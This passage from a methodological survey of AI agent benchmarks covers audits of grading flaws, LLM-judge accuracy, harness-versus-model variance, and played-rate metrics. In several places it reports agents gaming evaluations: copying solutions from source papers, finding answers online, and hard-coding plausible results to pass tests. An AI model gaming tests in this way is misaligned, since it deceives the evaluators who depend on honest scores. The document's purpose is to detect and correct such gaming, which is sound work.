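The audit flagged 431 of 2,385 trajectories from 15 benchmarks, or 18%. This average is not an estimate of how often agents exploit benchmarks, because 331 of the flagged trajectories came from one benchmark, Frontier Science, where agents often found the paper behind a research question and copied its solution. In the other benchmarks combined, the audit flagged about 5%. In addition, five of the groups, including SWE-bench Verified (21.7% flagged), contained only trajectories that had already looked suspicious.

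The two highest rates also need careful interpretation. For Frontier Science, the rate is 67.0% among runs that passed, but about 34% among all 960 runs. For AutoLab, 66.7% is the share of tasks with an exposure, and in at least two of those 24 tasks the agent did the work properly.

Shao and colleagues could calculate the gap in only five cases. The developers of EdgeBench, another agent benchmark, had themselves reported the scores in two of these.

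| Case | What gave the agent credit | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench | Full marks for an empty submission | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench | A loophole in the grading process | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench | Feedback that revealed hidden targets | 0.835 |
| Constructed test of causal reasoning | The order of the variables gave away the answer | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science | Access to the source paper | 0.447 |

The range of 0.45 to 1.00 applies only to these cases. Each had a known shortcut or grading fault that affected the score, and a second score for comparison. The table deliberately leaves out runs without a shortcut, which have a gap of zero. If 5% of an agent's runs used a shortcut worth 0.6, its average score would rise by only 0.03. The Frontier Science figure is the difference between the average score of runs that closely matched the source paper (0.850) and that of the rest (0.403), and the two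 groups may also have differed in other ways.

The audit used a language model, GPT-5.5 by default, as its judge. The judge read selected parts of each record and had to cite evidence for its verdict, and a separate step checked that the citations existed. Shao and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on 53 Frontier Science trajectories. The judge flagged 29 of the 38 in which the agent had copied the source, and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 in which the agent had derived the answer. The comparison left out the other three, in which the agent had relied on memory. The judge's precision, the share of its flags that were right, was 0.94, and its recall, the share of copied answers that it flagged, was 0.76. Because there were only 31 flags, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.79 to 0.98.

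The judge's precision may be lower on benchmarks where shortcuts are rare. Most runs in the labelled sample involved copying, so the judge had few chances to flag a run wrongly. With the same error rates and shortcuts in only 5% of runs, about four in five flags would be wrong. The judge must raise fewer false flags on some benchmarks, since it flagged none of the 820 trajectories in five of the groups and matched all 21 human labels on a sample from one of them. But most of the other benchmarks have no published comparison with human labels, so their rates are much less certain than they appear. GPT-5.5 also produced 283 of the Frontier Science trajectories, and a model may misjudge its own work in ways that this small comparison would not reveal.

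Agreement between two model judges doesn't prove that a task is sound, because both could miss the same flaw. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 to decide which of 74 benchmark tasks were sound enough to keep. Their consistency was good. They agreed on 69 tasks, and Gemini rejected the other five, which Opus accepted.

### Checks to run first

An evaluator can find many of these problems before paying for a full test. The cheapest check is to run an agent that does nothing, since it makes no calls to a model. Only one of the ten benchmarks in the 2025 audit reported a result for any trivial agent, but more developers now run this check. A do-nothing agent scored zero on all 300 tasks of *Anchor* (2026), which tests purchasing in business software, and on all 40 tasks of *CFAgentBench* (2026), which covers construction finance.

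The trivial agent should match the task. For a support desk, an agent that politely refuses every request is a better check than one that stays silent, because it would also pass a grader that requires a reply. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgment, includes a script that always rejects the proposed explanation, and confirms that the script scores zero on control tasks designed to catch it.

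A random agent, which picks among the available actions by chance, shows how much of a score luck can produce. It should be run over many episodes, because a single run could be unusually lucky. In *SciResearch-Eval*, a simple rule for choosing experiments scored 1 and random choice scored 0.11, so a score of 0.2 on that measure would be little evidence of skill. The check works best when an agent has few options. In a computer terminal, random typing almost never does anything useful, so a random agent's score of zero doesn't show that the task and grader are sound.

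A reference solver replays a known correct solution through the same harness and grader as a real agent. If the solver fails, the task may be impossible or the grader too strict. *Anchor*'s solver passed all 300 tasks and *CFAgentBench*'s passed all 40. The reference solutions in *AGIBenchmark* (2026) use only the tools that an agent can call, which matters because a script with special access could complete a task that no agent can.

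A successful reference solver shows only that one correct solution passes. τ-bench had reference solutions and still passed an agent that did nothing. A grader may also reject other correct solutions. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a question in BIRD, a test of writing database queries, that asks for the country with the smallest population. If two countries tie, one correct query returns both and another only one, and a grader that compares results would treat them as different.

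Evaluators can therefore also test the grader with correct solutions that take a different route and flawed ones that should fail. *AGIBenchmark* includes deliberately flawed solutions and checks that each fails for the intended reason. Zhang and colleagues also delete one check at a time from the grader and see whether any trial solution then gets the wrong grade. If none does, those solutions were not testing that check. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) similarly plants seven kinds of defect in a grader to see which ones its tests can detect.

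After a small pilot run, the evaluator should look at outliers. If strong agents all fail an easy task, the task may be impossible. If they pass only the hard ones, there may be a shortcut. Zhu and colleagues found the exposed server in CVE-Bench because agents kept passing that attack. The evaluator should then read the trajectories, as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team does with its logs. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) judges a failure by whether the instructions told the agent what the grader required. The agent is at fault if it forgot a stated requirement, but the task is at fault if the agent would have had to guess the name of a function that only the tests mention. None of these checks detects overfitting, in which developers tune an agent to the same tasks over many rounds.

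*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) has people review every failed run and change the grade only when the record shows that the agent met the requirements. It reports both the original and corrected scores, so readers can see how much the result depends on the grader. But a review limited to failures can only raise the score, so evaluators should also read a sample of the passes to look for shortcuts and lenient grades.

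## Separating the model from its harness and from chance

A correct grade shows that the agent solved the task, but not how much of the work the model did. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in ComtradeBench, where an agent downloads trade records page by page from an unreliable service and submits a clean copy. The original harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the data without the model's help. On the published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

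The researchers then left these steps to the models and compared the submissions with the true records. On a task with duplicate records, four of seven models scored 1, GPT-4o scored 0.4 and the other two scored 0. When the researchers had changed only the grader, all seven tied because the old harness submitted identical data for every model.

### What the harness controls

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, define a harness as three procedures. *C* builds the text that the model reads, *U* carries out the model's action and updates the state, and *T* determines when the episode ends. At each step *t*, the agent goes through

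*c*ₜ = *C*(*s*ₜ), then *a*ₜ ~ *π*(· | *c*ₜ), then (*o*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) ~ *U*(· | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

where *s* is the state, *c* the context, *a* the action and *o* the observation. The model supplies only *π*, the probability of each response to a given context.

Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for 8,025 episodes in total. They also built their own harness, in which they could switch off one mechanism at a time.

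Context building matters most in long episodes, because the model has only the information the harness sends it. In one test, the researchers set the input limit low enough to make summaries necessary, then stopped their harness from summarising old turns. The history overflowed the limit in 67 of 72 browser episodes with the model Qwen3.6-35B, and its score on those tasks fell from 0.44 to about 0.05. The five ordinary harnesses summarised in only 2–5% of episodes, so summarising can explain little of the difference between them.

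The tool format can waste tokens without changing the score. In one version of the format, the model had to search for a tool and then call it through a separate command. Qwen3.6-35B kept calling the tools directly by name, and the harness rejected the calls. This happened in 95 of 96 episodes on clinical calculations and tripled token use, but the score didn't change. Parsing can do more damage, because a parser built for one format may reject every tool call from a small model trained on another.

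Retries and stopping rules affect whether an agent delivers an answer. With the same model, the harness ZeroClaw hit the one-hour limit in 50 of the 96 calculation episodes, while Codex and Claude Code usually produced an answer. On the calculation and patient-history tasks, answer rates differed by up to 0.54 between harnesses. On questions that every harness answered, scores usually differed by only 0.02 to 0.06. Much of the apparent difference in reasoning between harnesses may therefore come from how often they deliver an answer.

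### Splitting up the variation

A *variance decomposition* estimates how much each part of the setup contributes to differences between scores. It treats a score as a sum:

score = overall average + model + harness + interaction + task + run

The model term is how far a model's average score is above or below the overall average, and the harness and task terms are defined the same way. The *interaction* is the extra gain or loss from pairing a particular model with a particular harness. The run term is how much the score changes when the same agent repeats the same tasks.

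Suppose two models each run twice in two harnesses, with these invented percentage scores:

| | Plain harness | Full harness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 38, 42 | 58, 62 | 50 |
| Model B | 48, 52 | 52, 56 | 52 |
| Average | 45 | 57 | 51 |

Each model's average is 1 point from the overall average of 51, and each harness's average is 6 points from it. If these effects only added up, model A would score 51 − 1 − 6 = 44 in the plain harness. It averages 40, so the interaction is −4 in that cell, and it is either +4 or −4 in the other cells. Each run is 2 points from its cell's average.

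The decomposition squares these distances, which gives a total of 57, made up of 1 for the model (2%), 36 for the harness (63%), 16 for the interaction (28%) and 4 for the run (7%). Which model scores higher also depends on the harness, since B leads by 10 points in the plain harness and A leads by 6 in the full one.

If we replace B with a weaker model that scores exactly 40 points lower in every run, the harness, interaction and run terms stay the same. But each model's average is now 19 points from the overall average, so the model term becomes 19², or 361. The model's share jumps from 2% to 87%, and the harness's falls from 63% to 9%. The harness still changes each model's score by as many points as before, so its percentage share reflects the choice of models and harnesses in the study as much as the effect of harnesses in general.

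Including tasks changes the shares again. If each run scores 30 points above its average on the easier half of the tasks and 30 points below it on the harder half, the task term contributes 900, which would be 94% of the variation in the original table. This variation would not affect the ranking, because every agent faces the same tasks. Tasks affect rankings when some suit one agent better than another.

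Wang and colleagues used the same balanced design, running every model in every harness. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12%, and repeated runs for 18%. On long patient histories, the harness and interaction together accounted for 40%. On data workflows, where agents rarely succeeded, repeated runs accounted for 40%, slightly more than the model did.

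The choice of models mattered here too. On patient histories, changing the harness produced 0.64 times as much variance as changing the model when all five models were included, but 1.45 times as much with only three of them.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2026) is one of the largest attempts to test agents under common conditions. It comprises 21,730 episodes with nine models on nine benchmarks, and cost about $40,000. The benchmarks cover web browsing, programming, scientific work and airline customer service. The models date from 2025 or earlier and include GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Before this, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of the models in the same harness.

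The team's software accepts any agent that offers a simple Python interface, runs it on hundreds of virtual machines at once, and logs every model call and its cost. This cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. The team ran most benchmarks with a harness built for that benchmark. It also ran three with a "generalist" harness that kept the same prompts and tools throughout, and ran one web benchmark, Online Mind2Web, with two specialised harnesses.

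Specialised harnesses beat the generalist harness in 11 of 12 comparisons on a short version of SWE-bench Verified, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. The generalist harness was cheaper in 20 of these 24 comparisons. On Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better in the Browser-Use harness and OpenAI models did better in SeeAct, an interaction like the one in the invented table. Costs there ranged from $171 for GPT-5 in SeeAct to $1,577 for Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use, although the accuracy of these two combinations differed by only two percentage points. The ninefold difference in cost cannot be attributed to the harness alone, because the model also differed.

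The team compared higher and lower reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. Accuracy was the same or lower with more reasoning in 21 of them. The paper's abstract describes this as reasoning "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but those 21 include ties. The high setting for Claude models was only 4,096 tokens, so the result may not hold for later models that reason at much greater length.

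Kapoor and colleagues then searched 1,634 records from three benchmarks with Docent, a tool that uses language models to find chosen behaviours in agent logs. In eight cases, an agent had found the benchmark's answers online. Other agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle outside its control, such as a crashed browser or a missing file. On AssistantBench, the benchmark's instructions were to return a blank if the agent could not find an answer, but the harness's instructions were to return an answer and set a separate flag. Some models explained why they were abstaining, and the explanation counted as a wrong answer.

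The most serious problem the team found was in τ-bench's official code, which includes a harness that gives the model worked examples. Some of these examples were the benchmark's own test tasks. The team discovered the leak only after paying for the runs, and excluded that harness from the results. The benchmark's grader could not have detected the leak because it does not receive the prompt.

### Why estimates from 2026 disagree

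Several later studies estimate how much the harness matters. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* tested each of eight models in the neutral harness Terminus-2 and in its vendor's harness. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed public results from two coding leaderboards. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran three models in three harnesses. *DeltaScience* (2026) tested 11 combinations of model and harness on scientific research tasks, including one model in two harnesses. *ComtradeBench* also ran three models in the four harnesses that come with τ-bench.

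| Source | Tasks | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* | 54 benchmarks | Range across models 5.2 times the range across harnesses |
| Bulut | SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% model, 38% harness, 9% pair |
| Bulut | SWE-bench Verified, 35 connected runs | 81% model, 14% harness, 5% pair |
| Bulut | Terminal-Bench 2.0, 143 runs | 88% model, 8% harness, 4% pair |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks | Harness variance 7.8 times model variance |
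| *DeltaScience* | 65 research tasks | Harness swap worth 11.0 points, model swaps worth 5.1 and 6.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 15 τ-bench retail tasks | Harness moves one model's score by up to 0.267 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the range of models each study compared. The Harbor comparison included models from the small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, so scores were bound to vary widely between models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard, because their argument is about models of similar ability. Their harnesses differed greatly, from one with no retries or checks to one that could detect loops and return to an earlier state. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points.

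They also report that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. Three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a percentage point, which is one success in 200 attempts, so chance could easily have produced them. The evidence that the harness has a large effect is much stronger.

Unbalanced data cause a different problem. Bulut uses an *item response model*, in which an agent's chance *p* of solving a task depends on its ability and the task's difficulty:

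log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = model + harness + pair − difficulty

The pair term represents the interaction between model and harness. Separating the terms requires results from the same models in several harnesses. But on SWE-bench Verified, 93 of 111 models appear in only one harness, and 39 of 65 harnesses have run only one model. If a company's own model does well in a harness that nobody else uses, the data can't show how much of the result is due to each. The estimated split then depends mostly on the assumptions of the statistical model.

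Bulut therefore removed models with only one harness and harnesses with only one model, repeating this until every remaining model and harness had at least two partners. This left ten models and ten harnesses, and the model's share rose from 53% to 81%. The share rose partly because the remaining agents differed more in ability. The total variance doubled, from about 3.1 to 6.3, while the harness variance fell only from 1.19 to 0.85. The estimates are also imprecise, with 95% intervals of 54–93% for the model and 2–39% for the harness. Terminal-Bench 2.0 provides stronger evidence because far more of its models and harnesses overlap, and its interval for the harness is only 4–14%.

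Data errors can also distort these shares. Two SWE-bench runs had broken result files, and including them would have raised the pair variance more than fivefold.

The DeltaScience result comes from a few swaps. Moving the model HY4 from the harness CodeBuddy to the harness DSH raised its score by 11.0 points, with a 95% interval of 6.7 to 15.4. Replacing HY4 with the smaller model from the same family in CodeBuddy lowered the score by 5.1 points, and replacing it with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in DSH lowered it by 6.0. The harness effect is convincing for HY4, which ran each task five times in each harness, and the effect was still 8.6 points when the team excluded runs that timed out. But testing one model in two harnesses can't show that harnesses generally matter more than models, and a much weaker replacement model would have made the effect of swapping models look larger.

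An average over models can also hide large effects in both directions. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared three coding harnesses with seven models and found no difference between them on average, but gaps for single models ranged from −14 to +9 points. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared vendors' own harnesses with a neutral one on 80 tasks and found no clear overall difference for either of two models. But for Claude Opus 4.8, the better harness depended on whether the task came from a code repository or a programming contest. The researchers made that split only after seeing the data, so the finding needs a fresh test. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) also found, across 66 combinations, that the best harness for a model changed with the kind of task, though with only one run per task.

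*MultiVerse* (2026) found only a modest tendency for weak models to gain the most from a good harness, and a low score in a bare harness did not reliably predict which combinations would improve.

### Chance and simulated users

The τ-bench result shows how easily chance can look like a harness effect. With 15 tasks, a swing of 0.267 is four tasks. If the agent had a 50% chance of passing each task, the standard deviation of a single score would be about 0.13, and the best and worst of four identical runs would differ by about 0.27 on average. Real tasks are more predictable than that, but Zhang, Motaali and colleagues describe the noise as similar in size to the differences between harnesses. They ran each combination once and found no statistically significant difference, so their estimate that the harness explains more variance than the model (2.9% against 0.8%) is weak evidence.

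Repeating runs reduces the variance of the average score, in inverse proportion to the number of independent runs. It can also reveal why an agent is inconsistent. GPT-4o solved ComtradeBench's duplicate-records task in 14 of 30 attempts. A single run would have produced either a perfect score or a zero. The model always began by requesting page 0, which does not exist. In the successful attempts it then tried another page number, and in the failures it repeated the same request until it gave up.

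A simulated user adds another source of variation. In τ-bench, the language model that plays the customer may phrase a request differently in each run, reveal a detail too early or omit one. If the evaluator repeats only whole episodes, the run term combines this variation with the agent's own. Using a different model to play the customer may also change how agents rank, since an agent that asks many questions could do well with a patient customer and badly with a vague one.

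The size of this effect on τ-bench is unclear. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues could not measure it because they used Claude Haiku 4.5, also one of their three agents, as the customer throughout. The earlier role swap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in Taboo suggests that the other participant can matter a great deal. An evaluator can treat the simulated customer like the harness, running every agent with at least two customer models and estimating the extra term.

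### When more tasks do not help

A common response to a noisy ranking is to add tasks. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, tested whether this works, using *generalizability theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates whether a ranking would survive a change in the test conditions. They applied it to 30,859 episodes, most of them from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. For a ranking of models, reliability is

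*R* = *V*<sub>model</sub> / (*V*<sub>model</sub> + *V*<sub>model×task</sub>/*n* + *V*<sub>model×harness</sub>/*h* + *V*<sub>rest</sub>/(*nh*))

where each *V* is a variance, *n* is the number of tasks and *h* is the number of harnesses. A value of 1 means that the ranking would not change with new tasks and harnesses, and a value near 0 means that it is mostly noise.

In an invented example, the variance is 1 for the model, 2 for model by task, 1 for model by harness and 3.3 for the rest. With 50 tasks and two harnesses, reliability is 0.64. Infinitely many tasks would raise it only to 0.67, because the model-by-harness variance would still be divided by two. Using four harnesses with the original 50 tasks would raise it to 0.77.

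The real data follow this pattern. Even with infinitely many similar tasks, the reliability of model rankings would rise by at most about 0.10, and on Online Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. Across the nine benchmarks, model rankings had reliabilities of 0.15 to 0.84, while rankings of complete agents (model plus harness) had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99. A leaderboard can therefore help a buyer choose an agent even when it is a poor guide to which model is better.

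Harnesses matter more in Hardy and colleagues' figures than in Bulut's, perhaps because the leaderboard often compares a generalist harness with one built for a single benchmark. The estimates are also uncertain because most of the leaderboard's benchmarks have only two harnesses. For Online Mind2Web, the 95% interval for the agreement between two harnesses' model rankings runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

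Spreading the same number of tasks over several benchmarks helps more for ranking models on agentic work in general. Hardy and colleagues project that reliability would rise from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine. They estimate that 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. Spreading tasks this way would not help a company that cares about only one kind of task.

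### What a report should disclose

Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose that every agent score come with a "harness card" that describes the setup. Together with the problems above, their proposal suggests that a report should include:

- the exact model, provider, reasoning setting and dates of the runs
- the harness version, prompts, tools, parsing rules, treatment of long histories, retries and checks, and the limits on steps and time
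- the model and prompt behind any simulated user
- the number of tasks and runs, the result of every attempt, and the share of episodes that ended without an answer
- the cost, and whether the ranking is of models or of complete agents

The dates of the runs matter because Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers change a model's weights without changing its name. Other researchers can use the results of every attempt to separate noise from the interaction between model and harness, which is impossible with only one run per model-harness combination.

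A card shows differences but doesn't measure their effect. To measure it, Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend running at least two models in two harnesses, with the tasks, environment and limits held constant. A cheaper option is to run every model in one fixed harness. This works fairly well on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Bulut estimated the models' abilities from runs in other harnesses and found that the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the models' results in the reference harness. A fixed harness can still favour models that suit it, so a company choosing an agent should test its shortlist in the harness it plans to use.

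## Testing whether a model can take part at all

A harness that suits one model can prevent another from playing. The second model then usually scores at or near zero, which can mean any of three things.

A model may be unable to follow the *protocol*, the rules for writing a reply. AgentBench's database tasks required the word "Action" followed by a query in the database language SQL. Liu and colleagues show that GPT-4, the best model they tested, instead answered one of these tasks with a short explanation of SQL's UPDATE command and a template full of placeholders.

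A model may be unable to take part because the harness cannot parse its replies. In clembench's Reference Game, one player describes one of three pixel images and the other has to identify it. In Hakimov and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 scored 100 on this game in English and 3 in Irish. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97 in Irish, so the Irish version was playable. GPT-5.4 completed 92.9% of its Irish games on average, which is the rate it would get by always finishing 13 of the 14 games and never finishing the other, so the parser probably rejected its Reference Game replies.

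A model may also follow the environment's rules and still fail the task. In one of AgentBench's household tasks, an agent had to put a clean bar of soap on a countertop. GPT-3.5 wrote its commands in the right format but kept opening and closing the same cabinet. GPT-4 found the soap on the countertop, washed it and put it back.

An evaluator can tell a model fault from a harness fault the same way as for a faulty task, by reading the raw replies next to the instructions and blaming the model only if it broke a clear instruction.

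### How episodes ended in AgentBench

Liu and colleagues recorded how each episode ended. Their figures come from models released mostly in 2023 and are now out of date, but they show how often those models failed before their skill at the task could affect the result. The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended in each way, averaged over the models, and leaves out the few that overflowed a model's context.

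| Environment | Ended normally | Invalid format | Invalid action | Turn limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux terminal | 75.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 23.9 |
| Database | 37.9 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| Knowledge graph | 30.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.9 |
| Card game | 51.2 | 38.5 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 14.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.5 |
| Household tasks | 13.1 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 22.1 |
| Web shopping | 54.9 | 17.2 | 0.0 | 27.8 |
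| Web browsing | 56.6 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 35.0 |

"Ended normally" means that the episode reached its proper end, whether or not the agent succeeded. An invalid action is a well-formed command that the environment does not allow, such as a household command outside the permitted set.

The same models broke the format in more than half of the database episodes and in none of the terminal episodes, so the ability to take part depends on the environment as well as the model. The failure categories may also depend on how each environment handles a bad reply. If an environment prompts the model again instead of ending the episode, the same difficulty may appear in the table as reaching the turn limit.

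Open-weight models, all of 70 billion parameters or fewer, failed on format in 10.4% of episodes and on invalid actions in 13.6%, compared with 6.0% and 4.6% for commercial models. These percentages don't quite match the table, whose format column averages 13.6%, higher than either group's format failure rate. The two sets of numbers were probably averaged differently, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The turn limit stopped 36.9% of open-weight episodes, more than the other two causes combined, and Liu and colleagues found that this happened mainly because models repeated themselves.

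### Played rate, quality and their product

An ending category says why an episode stopped but not how well the model was playing. clembench reports both. Beyer, Chalamalasetti and colleagues (2024), in *clembench2024*, describe the calculation:

1. If a player breaks the parsing rules, the Game Master stops the episode and counts it as not played. The *played rate* is the percentage of episodes that reach an end under the rules.
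2. Each completed episode gets a score from 0 to 100 for how well the players did. *Quality* is the average of these scores, and leaves out the aborted episodes.
3. The program averages both figures over the games, multiplies them and divides by 100.

Two invented models show why the parts matter more than the product.

| | Played | Quality | Score | Score if it completed every episode at the same quality |
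|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 80 | 32.0 | 80 |
| Model B | 90% | 36 | 32.4 | 36 |

Model A's developer should work on getting the model to follow the format, because perfect play in the episodes it already completes would raise its score only to 40. For model B, following the format flawlessly would add less than four points, while raising the quality of play to 80 would bring the score to 72, so its developer should work on improving play.

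When a test contains several games, the score is the average completion rate multiplied by the average quality, which can be higher than the model's result in any single game. Suppose a model completes every episode of one game with a quality of 20, and a fifth of the episodes of another with a quality of 100. Completion averages 60 percent and quality averages 60, so the score is 36, although the model earned an average of only 20 points per episode in each game.

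Hakimov and colleagues published both parts for nine models in 2026. These are the English results for the three smallest, with GPT-5.4 for comparison.

| Model | Played | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1% | 93.6 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 83.9% | 66.3 | 55.6 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 75.1% | 67.5 | 50.6 |
| Apertus-1.5-8B | 53.4% | 40.1 | 21.4 |

Gemma scored lower than Qwen only because it completed fewer episodes, and its quality was slightly higher. Part of the gap in scores may have little to do with skill. On the Reference Game, Gemma scored 17 in English and 93 in Bulgarian, and it is unlikely to describe images so much better in Bulgarian. Apertus aborts nearly half of its episodes and plays the rest poorly.

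People have no trouble with the format. Beyer and colleagues played 10 to 15 episodes of each of four games themselves, avoiding any game whose puzzles they had helped to create. They completed every episode, with an average quality score of 86.9. They knew the games well, so this is a standard for experts. Schlangen and colleagues reported in 2025 that the best model on their leaderboard, o3-mini, scored 82.2 on the same games.

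A played rate also applies only to the language in which the model was tested. In 2024, Llama-3-8B completed 100% of Reference Game episodes in English, 29% in Turkmen and 0% in Turkish.

### The episodes that quality leaves out

The quality score covers only completed episodes, which may not be typical. Beyer and colleagues found that GPT-4 completed every Reference Game episode in English, with a quality of 87.2, but only 73% in Chinese, with a quality of 88.6. Judged by quality alone, it played slightly better in Chinese, despite the unfinished episodes.

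Aborted episodes limit what we can conclude about skill. Out of 100 episodes of a single game, model A earns 3,200 points from the 40 it completes. If it had kept to the format in the other 60, it could have earned 0 to 6,000 more points, so its average would have been between 32 and 92. For model B, the range is 32.4 to 42.4. The clembench score is the bottom of each range because it counts every aborted episode as a zero. The same calculation gives roughly 21 to 68 for Apertus and 51 to 75 for Gemma. These ranges overlap, so the results don't show which of the two is better at the games themselves.

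The true value is probably below the quality figure in many cases, because hard episodes tend to be long and each extra reply is another chance to break the format. If a model has an independent 97% chance of getting the format right in each reply, it will complete 91% of three-reply episodes but only 40% of 30-reply episodes. Skill therefore affects the played rate too. In Taboo, a pair that finds the word on the first turn has fewer chances to break the format than a pair that needs three turns.

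A model can improve even while its quality falls. Suppose it completes 40 easy episodes out of 100 with an average quality of 80, then learns the format well enough to also complete 40 harder ones with a quality of 40. Its quality drops from 80 to 60, but its combined score rises from 32 to 48. A developer who watched only quality would miss this improvement. Chalamalasetti and colleagues' leaderboard describes the combined score as an indicator of both instruction-following and goal-directed conversation.

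Separating played rate from quality also doesn't catch every fault in the harness. All nine of Hakimov and colleagues' models scored 5 or less in the Spanish and Portuguese versions of Clean Up, a game in which two players sort objects into the right places. GPT-5.4 scored at least 99 in every other language. The most likely cause is the translated game or its scoring, since every model failed in the same two languages. An evaluator who looked only for low played rates would miss this fault. GPT-5.4 completed 99.8% of its Spanish episodes across all games, so nearly all of its Spanish Clean Up games counted as played, and the failure appeared as very low quality.

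### TALES and its entry test

Running a full test on a model that cannot play wastes money and produces an unclear score. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) puts a simple entry test before a suite of 122 text adventures, in which the player reads a description of a place and types short commands such as "get lamp". The researchers chose these games because players need no code or special syntax, which should make it easier to tell poor play from trouble with the interface.

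The harness is minimal. The model receives instructions to finish the game with the highest score, give a single short phrase each time, and try the command "help" when stuck. Each game lasts at most 100 steps, and most models play each game five times. The latest version covers 76 model configurations, some of which are the same model with different reasoning settings.

| Set of games | Tasks | Average steps in a known solution | Best score | Qwen3.5-4B |
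|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld (cooking) | 10 | 13.7 | 100 | 37.7 |
| TextWorldExpress (mixed short games) | 16 | 33.1 | 100 | 63.8 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 12 | 5.8 | 100 | 0.0 |
| ScienceWorld (school science) | 30 | 41.7 | 96.3 | 27.9 |
| Jericho (games written for human players) | 54 | 87.2 | 24.9 | 1.8 |

The four sets that researchers built for training agents are nearly solved, but Jericho is not. Some of its games take hundreds of steps, so even following a known solution earns only 58.2 within the step limit. With the limit set to 500 steps, GPT-6 Astra reached 66.9 and a known solution 95.8. Memory also helps on Jericho, because many of the games are old and well documented. On the first step of Zork I, the summary of Astra's reasoning included "I know the classic walkthrough".

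On ALFWorld, 26 of the 76 configurations scored exactly zero, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. This is a *floor effect*, in which scores bunch at the bottom and hide differences between models. The same 26 ranged from 0.7 to 21.8 on the whole suite. ALFWorld gives no credit for partial progress, and its error messages don't explain what went wrong. Solution length is not the reason for the zeros, because ALFWorld has the shortest solutions of the five sets. A strict parser is probably not the whole explanation, because TextWorldExpress has one too, and GPT-4o-mini scored 73.6 there and zero on ALFWorld.

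The entry test is a game called Simon Says. In the basic version, the environment gives the model an action at each turn and the model must repeat it. In the memory version, the model gets the whole list at the start and must work through it. Each correct action earns a point, and a wrong one restarts the game. The game requires no discovery or planning, so failure suggests that the model cannot keep to simple instructions over many turns, or that the harness cannot read its replies. Cui and colleagues advise users to stop testing a model that fails.

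### A threshold or only a correlation

As evidence for the test, Cui and colleagues report a correlation of 0.79 between average Simon Says scores and scores on the whole suite. The square of 0.79 is 0.62, so a linear fit to the Simon Says scores would account for about 62% of the variance in suite scores. They call the test a good heuristic, which is fair. The advice to stop depends on the stronger assumption that there is a *competency threshold*, a minimum level of basic skill below which the main score no longer reflects the ability it is meant to measure.

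A correlation between scores cannot establish that one task is an entry requirement for another. The single general factor that Haznitrama and colleagues found implies a correlation of about 0.68 between Terminal-Bench and τ-Bench, and neither is an entry requirement for the other. The correlation of 0.79 between Simon Says and text adventures is a little higher, but it may arise because better models are better at both.

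If the entry test marks a threshold, models that fail it should all do badly on the suite, while models that pass may do well or badly. Suppose 30 of 76 models fail, and 29 of them score below 5 on the suite. Skipping the suite for models that fail would then lose almost nothing. If those 30 models scored anywhere from 1 to 30, skipping it would lose useful results. Both patterns could produce similar correlations, so an evaluator needs to look at the individual models on each side of the proposed cut-off.

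Even the first pattern would not prove that the basic skill causes the difference. Better evidence would come from helping a failing model with that skill alone and checking whether its main score rises. The correlation is still useful enough for someone who only wants to avoid wasting money on hopeless runs.

### What the remedies change

Evaluators have several ways to let a weak model take part, and each one changes what the test measures.

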